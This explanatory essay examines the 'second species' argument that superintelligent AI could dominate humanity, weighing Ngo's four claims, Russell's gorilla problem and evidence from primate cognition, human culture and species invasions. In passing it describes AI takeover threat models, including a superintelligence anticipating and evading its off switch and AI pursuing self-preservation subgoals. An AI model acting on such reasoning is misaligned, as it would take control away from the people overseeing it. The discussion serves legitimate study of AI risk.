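# The argument that it is dangerous to be less intelligent than another species

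## The argument and its four steps

According to the second species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) more intelligent than humans would endanger humanity by making it only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. People who make the argument usually point to other animals. Gorillas' survival now depends mostly on what humans do, they argue, because humans are more intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the corresponding problem for humans and machines the gorilla problem. Russell also illustrates the argument with a story in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century.

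In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to two lines. The premise is that "AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is "That's scary". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Carlsmith uses this version when he doesn't have time for a longer one, sometimes adding that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

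Carlsmith writes that the logic is "very far from airtight". He values the comparison as an intuition pump, a philosophers' term for a story that draws out a reaction without showing that the reaction is right. The alien version has an extra weakness, since humans build the AIs that it likens to aliens. Carlsmith also regrets that the comparison casts the newcomer as a threat and a competitor, because meetings between different kinds of mind can go differently. He compares a filmmaker who befriended an octopus with an activist who lived among grizzly bears for thirteen summers, until one of them killed and ate him. The filmmaker was much more powerful than the octopus and did not harm her.

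So "more powerful" does not get to "scary" without some view of what the more powerful party wants. Carlsmith supplies one in a footnote. Given more time, he would add that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, humans won't be able to stop them. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in almost every cognitive domain.)

### Ngo's four claims

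Four years earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) set out the argument in about 15,000 words in *AGI safety from first principles*. He opens with a short version. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AIs will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of tasks that keep humans in control. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" and "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future".

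Ngo found this plausible but too thin to assess, because it rests on several vague concepts and intuitions. How much more intelligent would the AIs have to be? What would it mean for a machine not to want to obey? He therefore broke the argument into four claims and defended them one at a time. In Ngo's conclusion they run roughly as follows:

1. Humans will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that is, much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
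2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Training, the automated process that adjusts an AI system until it performs well, often rewards goal-directed behaviour, and some of the resulting goals will grow in scope when the system meets new situations.
3. By default those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what humans want. Human desires are complicated, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
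4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. Here Ngo attaches conditions: the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well humans cooperate.

He argues only that there is a significant chance of all four unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

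He also ranked his confidence. He was most confident in claim 1, then claim 4, then claim 3, and least confident in claim 2, in each case supposing that the earlier claims are true. That last condition affects how the ranking reads. Claim 4 comes second because Ngo thinks that *if* someone builds highly intelligent, misaligned agents, they would probably take control; he is less sure that anyone will build such agents. The chance that the whole argument is right is the product of the four conditional chances:

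P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Ngo ranked the four claims by probability but gave no numbers. For illustration, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would fit his ranking. Their product is about 0.3, so someone can find every claim more likely than not and still think the full argument is probably wrong. Ngo would still want that person to take the argument seriously. But he warns against extending this point to probabilities much below 1%, because a figure that low would suggest a basic confusion in the concepts.

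Ngo trusted the claim about motivation least. He sees the history of humanity as the main reason to expect that AGI would be a major event, but humans owed their success to more than intelligence. They also had what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", which an intelligent AI could lack. Ngo concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on treating AIs as if they were people, though he sees no clear way to avoid this altogether when reasoning about generally intelligent systems.

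### The argument in four steps

Ngo's claims are all about AI. He mentions animals only in his opening, as the reason for thinking that intelligence brings control. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) includes the comparison with animals in its premises: humans dominate other species primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities, a "species" with better abilities would take that dominance away, and AI will be such a species. Adding what Ngo and Carlsmith say about goals gives an argument in four steps.

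1. Humans control other species because they are more intelligent.
2. A party far more intelligent than humans could control humans.
3. AI will be such a party, with aims of its own.
4. Parties under the control of others with different aims tend to come to harm.

The argument depends mostly on two words, *intelligence* and *power*. *Intelligence* here means the ability to achieve aims across many kinds of situation by learning, predicting and planning. The definition requires breadth because, as AI Impacts points out, a calculator is better than any human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. *Power* is the ability to decide what happens, including to others, whatever that ability comes from. An army has power, and so does a person who holds the only key to the grain store.

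If "intelligence" simply meant whatever helps a party to get its way, the first two steps would be true by definition, and the gorilla example would add no evidence for them. A reader of Ngo's report raised roughly this objection to the definition he had borrowed, on which intelligence is doing well across a broad range of tasks. It makes intelligence beneficial by definition, and the reader wanted whether intelligence is beneficial to remain a question of fact. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, but admitted that he did not yet have one. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he compared intelligence with size. "Bigger" has no single criterion, because height, weight and width are different things, but people still understand the statement that some machines are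 bigger than people. A loose comparison of this kind seems good enough for a human and a gorilla, but it may not be for two parties with different strengths and weaknesses.

An invented case shows what each step adds to the argument. Suppose an AI system far more intelligent than any human runs all of a country's ports, and somebody argues that the country is therefore in danger.

The first step fails if humans rule other animals through something other than intelligence, perhaps sheer numbers or the tools that earlier generations left behind. The example of the gorillas would then give no reason to think that the port system's intelligence will put it in charge of anything. AI Impacts casts some doubt on this step by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense.

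Suppose instead that intelligence did put humans above gorillas, but the second step fails because extra intelligence stops helping beyond some point. It doesn't open a locked door or stop a person from pulling a plug. The port system could then give brilliant advice, but the harbour master could still overrule it. AI Impacts quotes a reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that humanity has an off switch too, and that chimpanzees have never flicked it because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent, he says, would do this better than humans do.

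The third step has two parts, and the argument depends on both. If AI never becomes that intelligent, the case doesn't arise. If it does, but the port system has only the aims its operators gave it, and those are the right ones, it could seize the ports but would have no reason to.

If the fourth step fails, the system takes over and has different aims from the population, but people still live well under it, perhaps because its aims don't interfere with theirs. Ngo hardly needs this step, because he defines misaligned goals as ones that aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and that trade off against human goals, so his definition already includes harm. The condition in step 4 is only that the aims are *different*, which is weaker. A stamp collector and a birdwatcher, for example, have different aims that don't conflict. We need evidence to settle whether different aims would come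 into conflict once one party is in control.

### Three conclusions

"In danger" can mean at least three things, and writers switch between them. The weakest is that humans' fate would depend on AI's decisions, whether or not any harm resulted. A stronger meaning is that humans would probably come to harm. The strongest is that AI would probably destroy humanity.

Bostrom's sentence about gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the weakest versions of the argument. He wrote that, as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, so the fate of humanity would come to depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence. The publisher's description of the book also leaves the outcome open, since whether humanity survives would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Russell's gorilla problem is similar, since he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy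 and autonomy. Carlsmith's two lines go only slightly further. He writes of agents in whose power humans might find themselves helpless, and makes the rest conditional on a conflict of goals.

Ngo and AI Impacts conclude that there would be harm. Ngo argues that humans would lose control of the future, and with it the ability to make it worthwhile. AI Impacts write that the future would "lose most of its value". Both describe a catastrophe that some or all living humans might survive, although AI Impacts do mention extinction among the effects of human dominance on other animals. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a conclusion somewhere in between. In a passage that AI Impacts also quote, he said that two species that both want to be dominant, when only one can be, are going to have conflict. He did not say there who would lose.

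Each conclusion needs more premises than the last. Dependence needs only the first two steps and the part of the third about AI's abilities. The AI's aims do not matter for dependence, because a population under a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still be dependent on it. (Some political philosophers would call such a population dominated, and object to that in itself.) Probable harm also needs the AI's separate aims and the fourth step. Probable destruction needs a further premise that none of the four steps contains, which is a reason why an AI with different aims would leave no room for humans at all. People who argue that extinction is likely have offered such reasons, most often that nearly any goal gives a capable agent cause to gather resources, and that humans depend on the same resources.

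### How people argue in practice

Özgecan Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied which of these arguments people make on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of two- to three-hour interviews whose guests include scientists, executives and critics of AI. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and broke it into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two results and produced the final version. It contained 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The models labelled 106 of those pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The same models then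 grouped chains that relied on the same causal mechanism.

One pessimistic mechanism depends only on the difference in intelligence between AI and humans. In these arguments, AI passes the human level and becomes so much more intelligent that it can predict and exploit humans, who can neither control it nor bargain with it. Koçak and colleagues counted 6 chains of this kind, from 4 speakers. Arguments from misaligned aims were more common, at 14 chains from 12 speakers. In these, the AI pursues its own goals, acquires subgoals such as self-preservation, and displaces humans because most possible goals have no place for them.

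The figures are small, and guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later grouping into mechanisms, which produced the 6 and the 14. The groups are also less distinct than the counts suggest. An entity that *exploits* less intelligent beings already has some use for them, so even the argument from the gap alone seems to rest on an implicit assumption about aims.

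The most common objection from optimists on the podcast, with 10 chains from 10 speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, so AI won't soon be the party the third step describes. Another 6 chains, from 5 speakers, accepted that AI might become very intelligent but denied that it would seek dominance. They argued that humans do so because natural selection made them that way, whereas engineers design AI. Four speakers thought that oversight and off switches would keep humans in control however intelligent AI became. Only one argued that the gap itself would prevent conflict, because entities with astronomically different capabilities have no interests in common to fight over.

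## Gorillas and chimpanzees: why humans have power over other animals

In a 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Stuart Russell described the gorilla problem as "the problem of creating something more intelligent than your own species". He said the ancestors of gorillas did this a few million years ago, and he imagined today's gorillas meeting to discuss whether it was a good idea and concluding that it was a terrible one. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow", he writes in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book.

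Russell uses the gorillas to illustrate dependence. Some people protect gorillas and others clear their forests, and the gorillas cannot influence which group wins. In this example the decisive moment comes early, because the gorillas could do nothing about human power once humans had it. The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because AI researchers know what they are trying to build, whereas the ancestors Russell mentions, who were humans' ancestors as much as gorillas', made no decision at all.

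In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees, or Neanderthals, never flicked humanity's off switch, and mimes choking to show where the switch is. He says a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. His point is that being physically able to stop an opponent may be of little use if the opponent can see the attack coming.

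A chimpanzee can kill a person, but as far as anyone knows it has no idea of humanity as something it could switch off, so its failure to try is poor evidence of human foresight. Humans do have the equivalent idea about computers. Alan Turing discussed turning off the power in 1951, though he didn't put much faith in it. Neanderthals would be a closer comparison, but researchers still disagree about why they disappeared.

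Few dispute that humans control other species, but both comparisons assume the first step of the argument, that humans have this control *because* they are more intelligent. Human brains are about three times the size of those of the great apes, but humans also have language, large-scale cooperation and a vast stock of inherited tools. Only one living species has this kind of power, so there is no second case to help separate these possible causes.

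### What apes and young children can do

Experiments can at least establish which mental abilities set humans apart. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The *general intelligence hypothesis* is that a bigger brain improves every mental ability, from memory to planning, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to learn everything else. If so, children who have not started school should do much better than apes on social tasks and about as well on physical ones.

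The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with humans, and none of the participants had seen the tests before. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its container moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. The remaining six concerned other minds, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

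| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The chimpanzees and children had equal scores on the physical tasks overall, but each group did better on some of them. When they had to use a stick to fetch an out-of-reach reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. The chimpanzees were also better at adding quantities together. The children were better at using a noise or a change in an object's shape to work out where a reward was. They also beat the apes at five of the six social tasks, and by far the largest gap was in social learning.

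Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis, but they also offered an alternative interpretation. The children did better on the causal tasks that didn't require handling a tool, so the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

There are other reasons for caution. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which probably makes the physical scores look more alike than the underlying abilities are. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The researchers chose toddlers because school and writing had not yet had much effect on them, but this means the test can show only which abilities develop first. No one can raise children outside any culture to find out how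 well they would reason as adults.

Later results raise doubts about how finely the test separates species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which unexpectedly did about as well as apes. A 2020 study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, found a similar result for ravens. Either the tasks are too coarse to detect real differences among animals, or those differences are smaller than people tend to assume. The gap in social learning between two-year-old children and apes is too large for either possibility to explain.

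### Accumulated culture

If the clearest early difference is that human children copy other people, human power may come mostly from the knowledge and skills they can copy. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) make this case in *The cultural niche*. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain how humans came to live in almost every habitat on land. They argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of those habitats.

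Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed in 1845 with two ships to look for the North West Passage. No British polar expedition had been better equipped, and it carried a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died, from starvation and scurvy and perhaps also from lead in the tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on that island for almost a thousand years, and the Inuit name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors had the same kind of brains as the Inuit and about two years to work out how to survive there. In 1903 Roald Amundsen came to the island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his crew.

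Boyd and colleagues also describe a case in which local people lost the knowledge themselves. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. When other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island around 1862 and brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew. Nothing suggests that the group had become less intelligent when it lost the tools.

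This kind of knowledge gives people power over animals as well as the weather. A seal keeps several breathing holes open in the ice, so a lone hunter may wait for hours at the wrong one. Central Inuit hunters therefore worked in teams and watched as many holes as possible. Each hunter had a harpoon with a detachable head that held the seal on a line. Their advantage over the seal came from a method that many people had developed over a long time, and from having learned to use it together.

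Copying alone would not produce such methods, and Boyd and colleagues explain why with a model. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the right behaviour for the local conditions is worth 10 points and that working it out for yourself takes away 3. An individual learner ends up with 7. Someone who copies a learner avoids that loss and gets nearly 10, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from others who were themselves copying, and the conditions may have changed since anyone last checked. The copiers' average therefore falls until it reaches 7. At that point nobody gains by switching, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

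So culture helps only if it also improves what there is to copy. That can happen when people copy in hard cases and work things out in easy ones, when each generation makes small improvements to a design it has inherited, or when learners copy whoever is most successful. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer fixed a kind of rudder to his kayak to hold it steady while he fired a gun. It worked badly, but younger hunters imitated it. They were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them under the waterline, where the device turned out to work. Over the next fifty years others refined it. People can even benefit from practices they misunderstand. Fijian women avoid certain toxic fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, but when researchers asked why, they gave quite different reasons.

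The timing also favours the cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and skulls from early in that period held brains about as large as today's. But people did not farm for roughly the first 290,000 years, and cities came later. If large brains were enough, humans should have had most of their power from the beginning. Brain size is a crude measure, and the organisation of the brain may have kept changing. Humans also had considerable power before farming. They had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and many large animals died out as they spread. But the human population has grown from a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion today, which is far too fast for changes in the brain to be the main cause.

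### Does culture depend on intelligence?

Bostrom accepts much of this history but still attributes human power to the brain. In his talk he calls technology the proximate, or immediate, cause of modern human productivity, and the human mind the ultimate cause. He compares Kanzi, an ape who learned to use about 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their common ancestor, so in Bostrom's view the differences between their brains can't be very complicated, and a handful of fairly minor changes must have led from using broken branches as tools to building intercontinental missiles. Elsewhere, Bostrom attributes complex social organisation and the accumulation of scientific and technical advances to human brains.

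Boyd and colleagues concede part of this. They write that sophisticated, flexible cognition matters too, and that chimpanzees, "despite earnest efforts", cannot be socialised into humans. They also describe a loop in which useful knowledge favoured brains that were better at acquiring it, and those brains then built up more knowledge. Some evidence links social skill directly to brain size. In *Reading wild minds* (2017), primates of seven species played simple competitive games against humans, which tested how well they could anticipate another mind. Differences in brain volume between the species predicted the results, but the size of their social groups did not.

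The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bostrom is right that any explanation of why humans have power over chimpanzees, and not the other way round, must include a difference in brains. But humans have so much more power now than they had 100,000 years ago almost entirely because of accumulated knowledge and larger, better organised societies. The comparison with AI needs more than the claim that brains are the ultimate cause of human power. A certain kind of brain may have been necessary for that power while a still better one would add rather little, and the history of a single species cannot rule this out.

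### Moths, calculators and crabs

AI Impacts lists the cultural explanation as one of three objections to the second species argument. Another is that smarter animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants, for example, don't dominate moths, though this proves little because the two have almost nothing to compete over. Boyd and colleagues give better examples. Chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far smarter than opossums, yet none of these animals has spread across the world as humans have. Even where chimpanzees hunt monkeys, they don't control what happens to monkeys in general.

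Power seems to have risen sharply once, when a species became able to build on what earlier generations had learned, rather than steadily with intelligence. This is a problem for reasoning from gorillas to humans, because humans already have this ability and gorillas don't. For AI to have as much power over humans as humans have over gorillas, there would have to be another such threshold above human intelligence, or AI would have to be so much better than humans at accumulating and using knowledge that the effect was similar. The gorilla case doesn't help decide whether either is true.

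In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book, Russell discusses a crude version of the calculator objection, which holds that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He rightly puts this among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation". AI Impacts use the calculator to make the better point that "cognitive abilities" covers many things and nobody has specified which of them a species needs in order to dominate.

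Russell gives part of an answer by noting that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that this does not protect them. An advantage in one ability may therefore give no power, and a machine could be worse than humans at something and still have power over them. The evidence from children and from the Arctic suggests that some abilities do matter, above all learning from others and adding to what they know, neither of which a calculator can do.

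The economist Blair Fix rejects the emphasis on intelligence. On his blog Economics from the Top Down, he argued in 2023 that competence, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, is what counts in evolution. Most competence involves no understanding. Viruses take over the machinery of a cell without knowing any genetics, and people digest their breakfast without knowing how. Fix writes that AI systems have no such competence. Humans design their "metabolism" and feed them electricity, and if people stopped maintaining the computers, the intelligence would last a few seconds. He thinks that only immensely long evolution could produce a machine able to sustain itself, and that until then the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero".

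Fix is right that humans have power over gorillas partly because humans can live without them, whereas today's AI systems can't run without humans. But he draws too strong a conclusion from this difference. A king depends on farmers for food, which gives him a reason to keep them working, and he can do that while ruling them. Machines also wouldn't have to evolve a metabolism from scratch, since humans have already built power stations and factories. Fix gave driving as an example of a basic skill that machines struggle to copy, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Competence in his sense is also different from power. An Ebola outbreak can kill most of the gorillas in a forest, but the virus can't choose to spare them or set aside a reserve.

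Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, also judges intelligence by survival, and argues that intelligent species have a poor record of it. He defines general intelligence as a judgement about how well something copes across many situations, whereas most definitions treat it as an ability that the thing has. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for several billion. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about three-quarters of all species died out, the survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets that could shelter in burrows or water. Mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. Larger-brained mammals today face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, although among birds larger brains go with lower death rates. Klotz adds that humans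 have invented several ways of destroying themselves within 300,000 years, which no other species has done.

Klotz's comparison of ages is uneven because he compares one species, humans, with whole groups of species. Horseshoe crabs as a group are ancient, but so are mammals, whose fossils go back more than 200 million years. He also admits that the surviving ancient groups are the lucky ones, that human culture changes far faster than genes do, and that 300,000 years is too short a time to settle anything. His claim that general intelligence *inevitably* produces the means of self-destruction is based on one species, as is the claim that it produces dominance.

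Even if Klotz is right, the first step of the argument still holds, because a species can last a long time without having power. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, yet they have no influence over the companies that catch hundreds of thousands of them each year for their blood, which is used to test drugs for bacterial contamination. Nor would it help gorillas if human intelligence proved self-destructive, since a nuclear war could kill them too. Klotz's paper is more relevant to what people should expect of AI. Most writers attribute the danger to misaligned aims, but Klotz argues that powerful general abilities would carry a risk even in a well-aligned system. If so, a superintelligence could endanger the humans who depend on it even if it wanted only what they want.

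### If the cause is collective

The evidence supports a modified first step of the argument, which is that humans control other animals because human groups can accumulate knowledge over generations and act on it together, and because individual humans have the mental abilities this requires. One unarmed person in a forest poses little threat to a gorilla, despite being more intelligent.

On this version, AI should be compared with humanity as a whole, including its libraries, armies and institutions. A system could be more intelligent than any individual human and still be less powerful than humanity. AI systems would not need to be united to have power over humans. Poachers and conservationists want opposite things, but humans still decide what happens to gorillas. Humanity could similarly become dependent on AI systems with conflicting goals.

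In some respects AI systems seem well placed to build up collective ability. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of what humans know, and most of that is lost when the person dies. Russell predicted in his 2017 talk that soon after machines learned to read with understanding, they would have read everything humans ever wrote. A trained AI system is also a very large file of numbers, so engineers can run as many copies as they have computers for, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original. What one copy learns later doesn't pass to the others automatically, but it can leave notes for them, or engineers can use its experience to train the next version. An epidemic like the one that left the Polar Inuit without kayaks would do no lasting damage to a population of AI copies as long as one survived.

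Easy copying can put a great many AI researchers to work at once, but the model of copying suggests a limit to this advantage. A million identical copies know no more than one of them does. They gain as a group only if some of them discover things, by doing experiments or trying new methods, and the others can tell which results to trust. Otherwise they all share the same mistakes.

Humans also have a way of keeping up with AI systems that gorillas never had with humans. Gorillas cannot read a veterinary manual or a plan for a new road through their forest, but people can read what AI systems write, and may be able to learn from them as Amundsen learned from the Netsilik. How much this would protect people depends on whether they understood what they were learning. If an AI's methods became too complicated for anyone to follow, people could still use them, as the Fijian women use their food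 taboos, but they would have to trust that the methods were good for them.

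## What happens when a new species arrives: evidence from extinctions and invasions

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his book *Robot*, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the sentence better known in his 2000 *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

Moravec's example was South America. He wrote that ten million years ago, sea separated it from North America, and its mammals were marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems came south. According to Moravec, they wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

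Moravec expected robots to affect humans in the same way if markets were completely free. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could pay. Humans would die because they couldn't afford to live, even if nobody attacked them. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

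Joy called this a "textbook dystopia". He set it beside a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off amounted to suicide. Joy worried most that robots, like engineered organisms, could copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

If a "superior" competitor just means the one that survives, no evidence could count against Moravec's principle. But his example specifies the advantages and how long the process took, so we can check it against fossils.

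### The Great American Biotic Interchange

Biologists call this exchange of animals the Great American Biotic Interchange. Northern mammals did fare better in it. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 45% of South America's living mammal genera (groups of closely related species) descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of those in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

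Moravec was wrong, however, about which animals lived in South America. Marsupials and their relatives shared the continent with sloths, armadillos, monkeys, rodents and many kinds of hoofed mammals. The hoofed mammals, the continent's closest equivalent to deer, were not marsupials.

Palaeontologists had mostly explained the imbalance by supposing that the northern immigrants branched into many new genera after arriving. Carrillo and colleagues tested this against three alternatives: that northern mammals crossed at a higher rate, that more southern natives died out, and that the north had more kinds of mammal to send. They used 19,878 fossil records, only 3,019 of them from South America. Their statistical model estimated how likely a genus was to leave a known fossil on each continent and corrected for the difference.

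The table gives their estimates of how fast native genera died out and how fast genera spread to the other continent. All rates are per genus per million years.

| Period (millions of years ago) | Extinction of northern natives | Extinction of southern natives | Spread north to south | Spread south to north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Pliocene (5.3–2.6) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
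| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6–0.126) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The large difference was in extinctions among the southern natives. At a rate of 0.32, roughly a quarter of their genera died out every million years in the Pliocene, which left fewer to go north later. Northern genera were no more likely to cross than southern ones, and the immigrants in the south did not branch out significantly faster than those in the north.

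The timing does not fit Moravec's story well. Southern extinctions peaked before most of the immigrants came. During the main wave of crossings, southern natives died out no faster than northern ones. But each period lasted millions of years, so a few early arrivals could still have caused much of the extinction.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest several causes. Southern South America became cooler and drier at the end of the Pliocene. In the Argentine Pampas, 37% of genera and 53% of species died out about 3.3 million years ago, around the time a meteorite struck the region. Northern predators may also have killed animals that had not evolved alongside anything like them. In the press release *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today* (2020), Faurby said that these predators seem to have been more efficient than the southern ones, perhaps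 because they had more specialised teeth or larger brains. This conjecture is the nearest thing to support for Moravec's point about nervous systems.

In an interview with Azar (2020), *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, Carrillo added parasites and diseases to the list. He said it was an oversimplification to call southern mammals simply less competitive. Most of the southern fossils come from temperate regions, so he could not tell whether tropical animals suffered in the same way. *Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama* is closer to Moravec's account for open country, where northern mammals "steadily replaced" southern ones. But South America's birds, bats and smaller rainforest mammals mostly survived.

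### Competitors that never met

Moravec's pouched "tigers" were probably the sparassodonts, extinct relatives of the marsupials. They were South America's main mammalian predators for most of the past 65 million years, and one of the last was a sabre-toothed hunter of about 120 kilograms. Cats and dogs from the north later filled the same role, and many palaeontologists long assumed they had driven the sparassodonts out.

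Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, examined 352 fossils from 66 species of sparassodonts, the native predators of the title. About 17 million years ago, sparassodont species began to die out faster than new ones formed. The first northern carnivores arrived ten million years later. They belonged to the raccoon family and ate a mixed diet, so they were hardly rivals. The cats, dogs and weasels that might have competed with sparassodonts arrived only after sparassodonts were extinct.

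Tarquini and colleagues found that the rate at which sparassodonts died out was linked to the number of prey species, the climate and the rise of the Andes, but not to the number of rival predator species. These are correlations, and a colder climate could have killed predators and prey separately. Still, newcomers can't have outcompeted sparassodonts that had died out before the newcomers arrived.

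The sabre-tooths are the clearest example, because the southern *Thylacosmilus* and the northern *Smilodon* look like obvious competitors. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which each left fossils and concluded that the two probably never lived in the same places. Its main comparison used only 28 fossils, so it adds little on its own, but it agrees with the dates.

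### Do bigger brains help?

Too many factors affected the Interchange to isolate the effect of intelligence. Biologists can test that effect more directly by studying animals that people have released in new places, using brain size as a rough measure of intelligence. Because large animals have large brains, researchers compare each species' brain size with that of other species of similar body size.

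Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected records of mammals that people had introduced outside their native range. The analysis covered 66 species, and the animals established a lasting population in 343 of 446 attempts. Species with larger brains for their size succeeded more often, even after the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the number of habitat types the species could use. The number released predicted success better than relative brain size did.

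Other groups of animals give mixed results. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that successful invaders among amphibians and reptiles also had relatively large brains, except in Australasia. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) found no detectable effect of brain size among parrots in the United States. Only the time since a species first appeared there had a detectable effect, though the study used a simple statistical model. All three studies measured whether the newcomers settled. A species can settle without doing much harm to others, so the results support Moravec's idea that brains help a new arrival, but not his idea that the natives then disappear.

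Large brains may not help species that have to live with a powerful newcomer. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 mammal species by their categories on the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species. It used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. As Klotz also notes, large-brained mammals are at greater risk because they breed slowly. In this study, the risk came from long pregnancies and late weaning, probably because slow breeders can't replace animals that people kill. The researchers found no separate benefit from the brain itself, and in primates a larger brain was also directly associated with higher risk.

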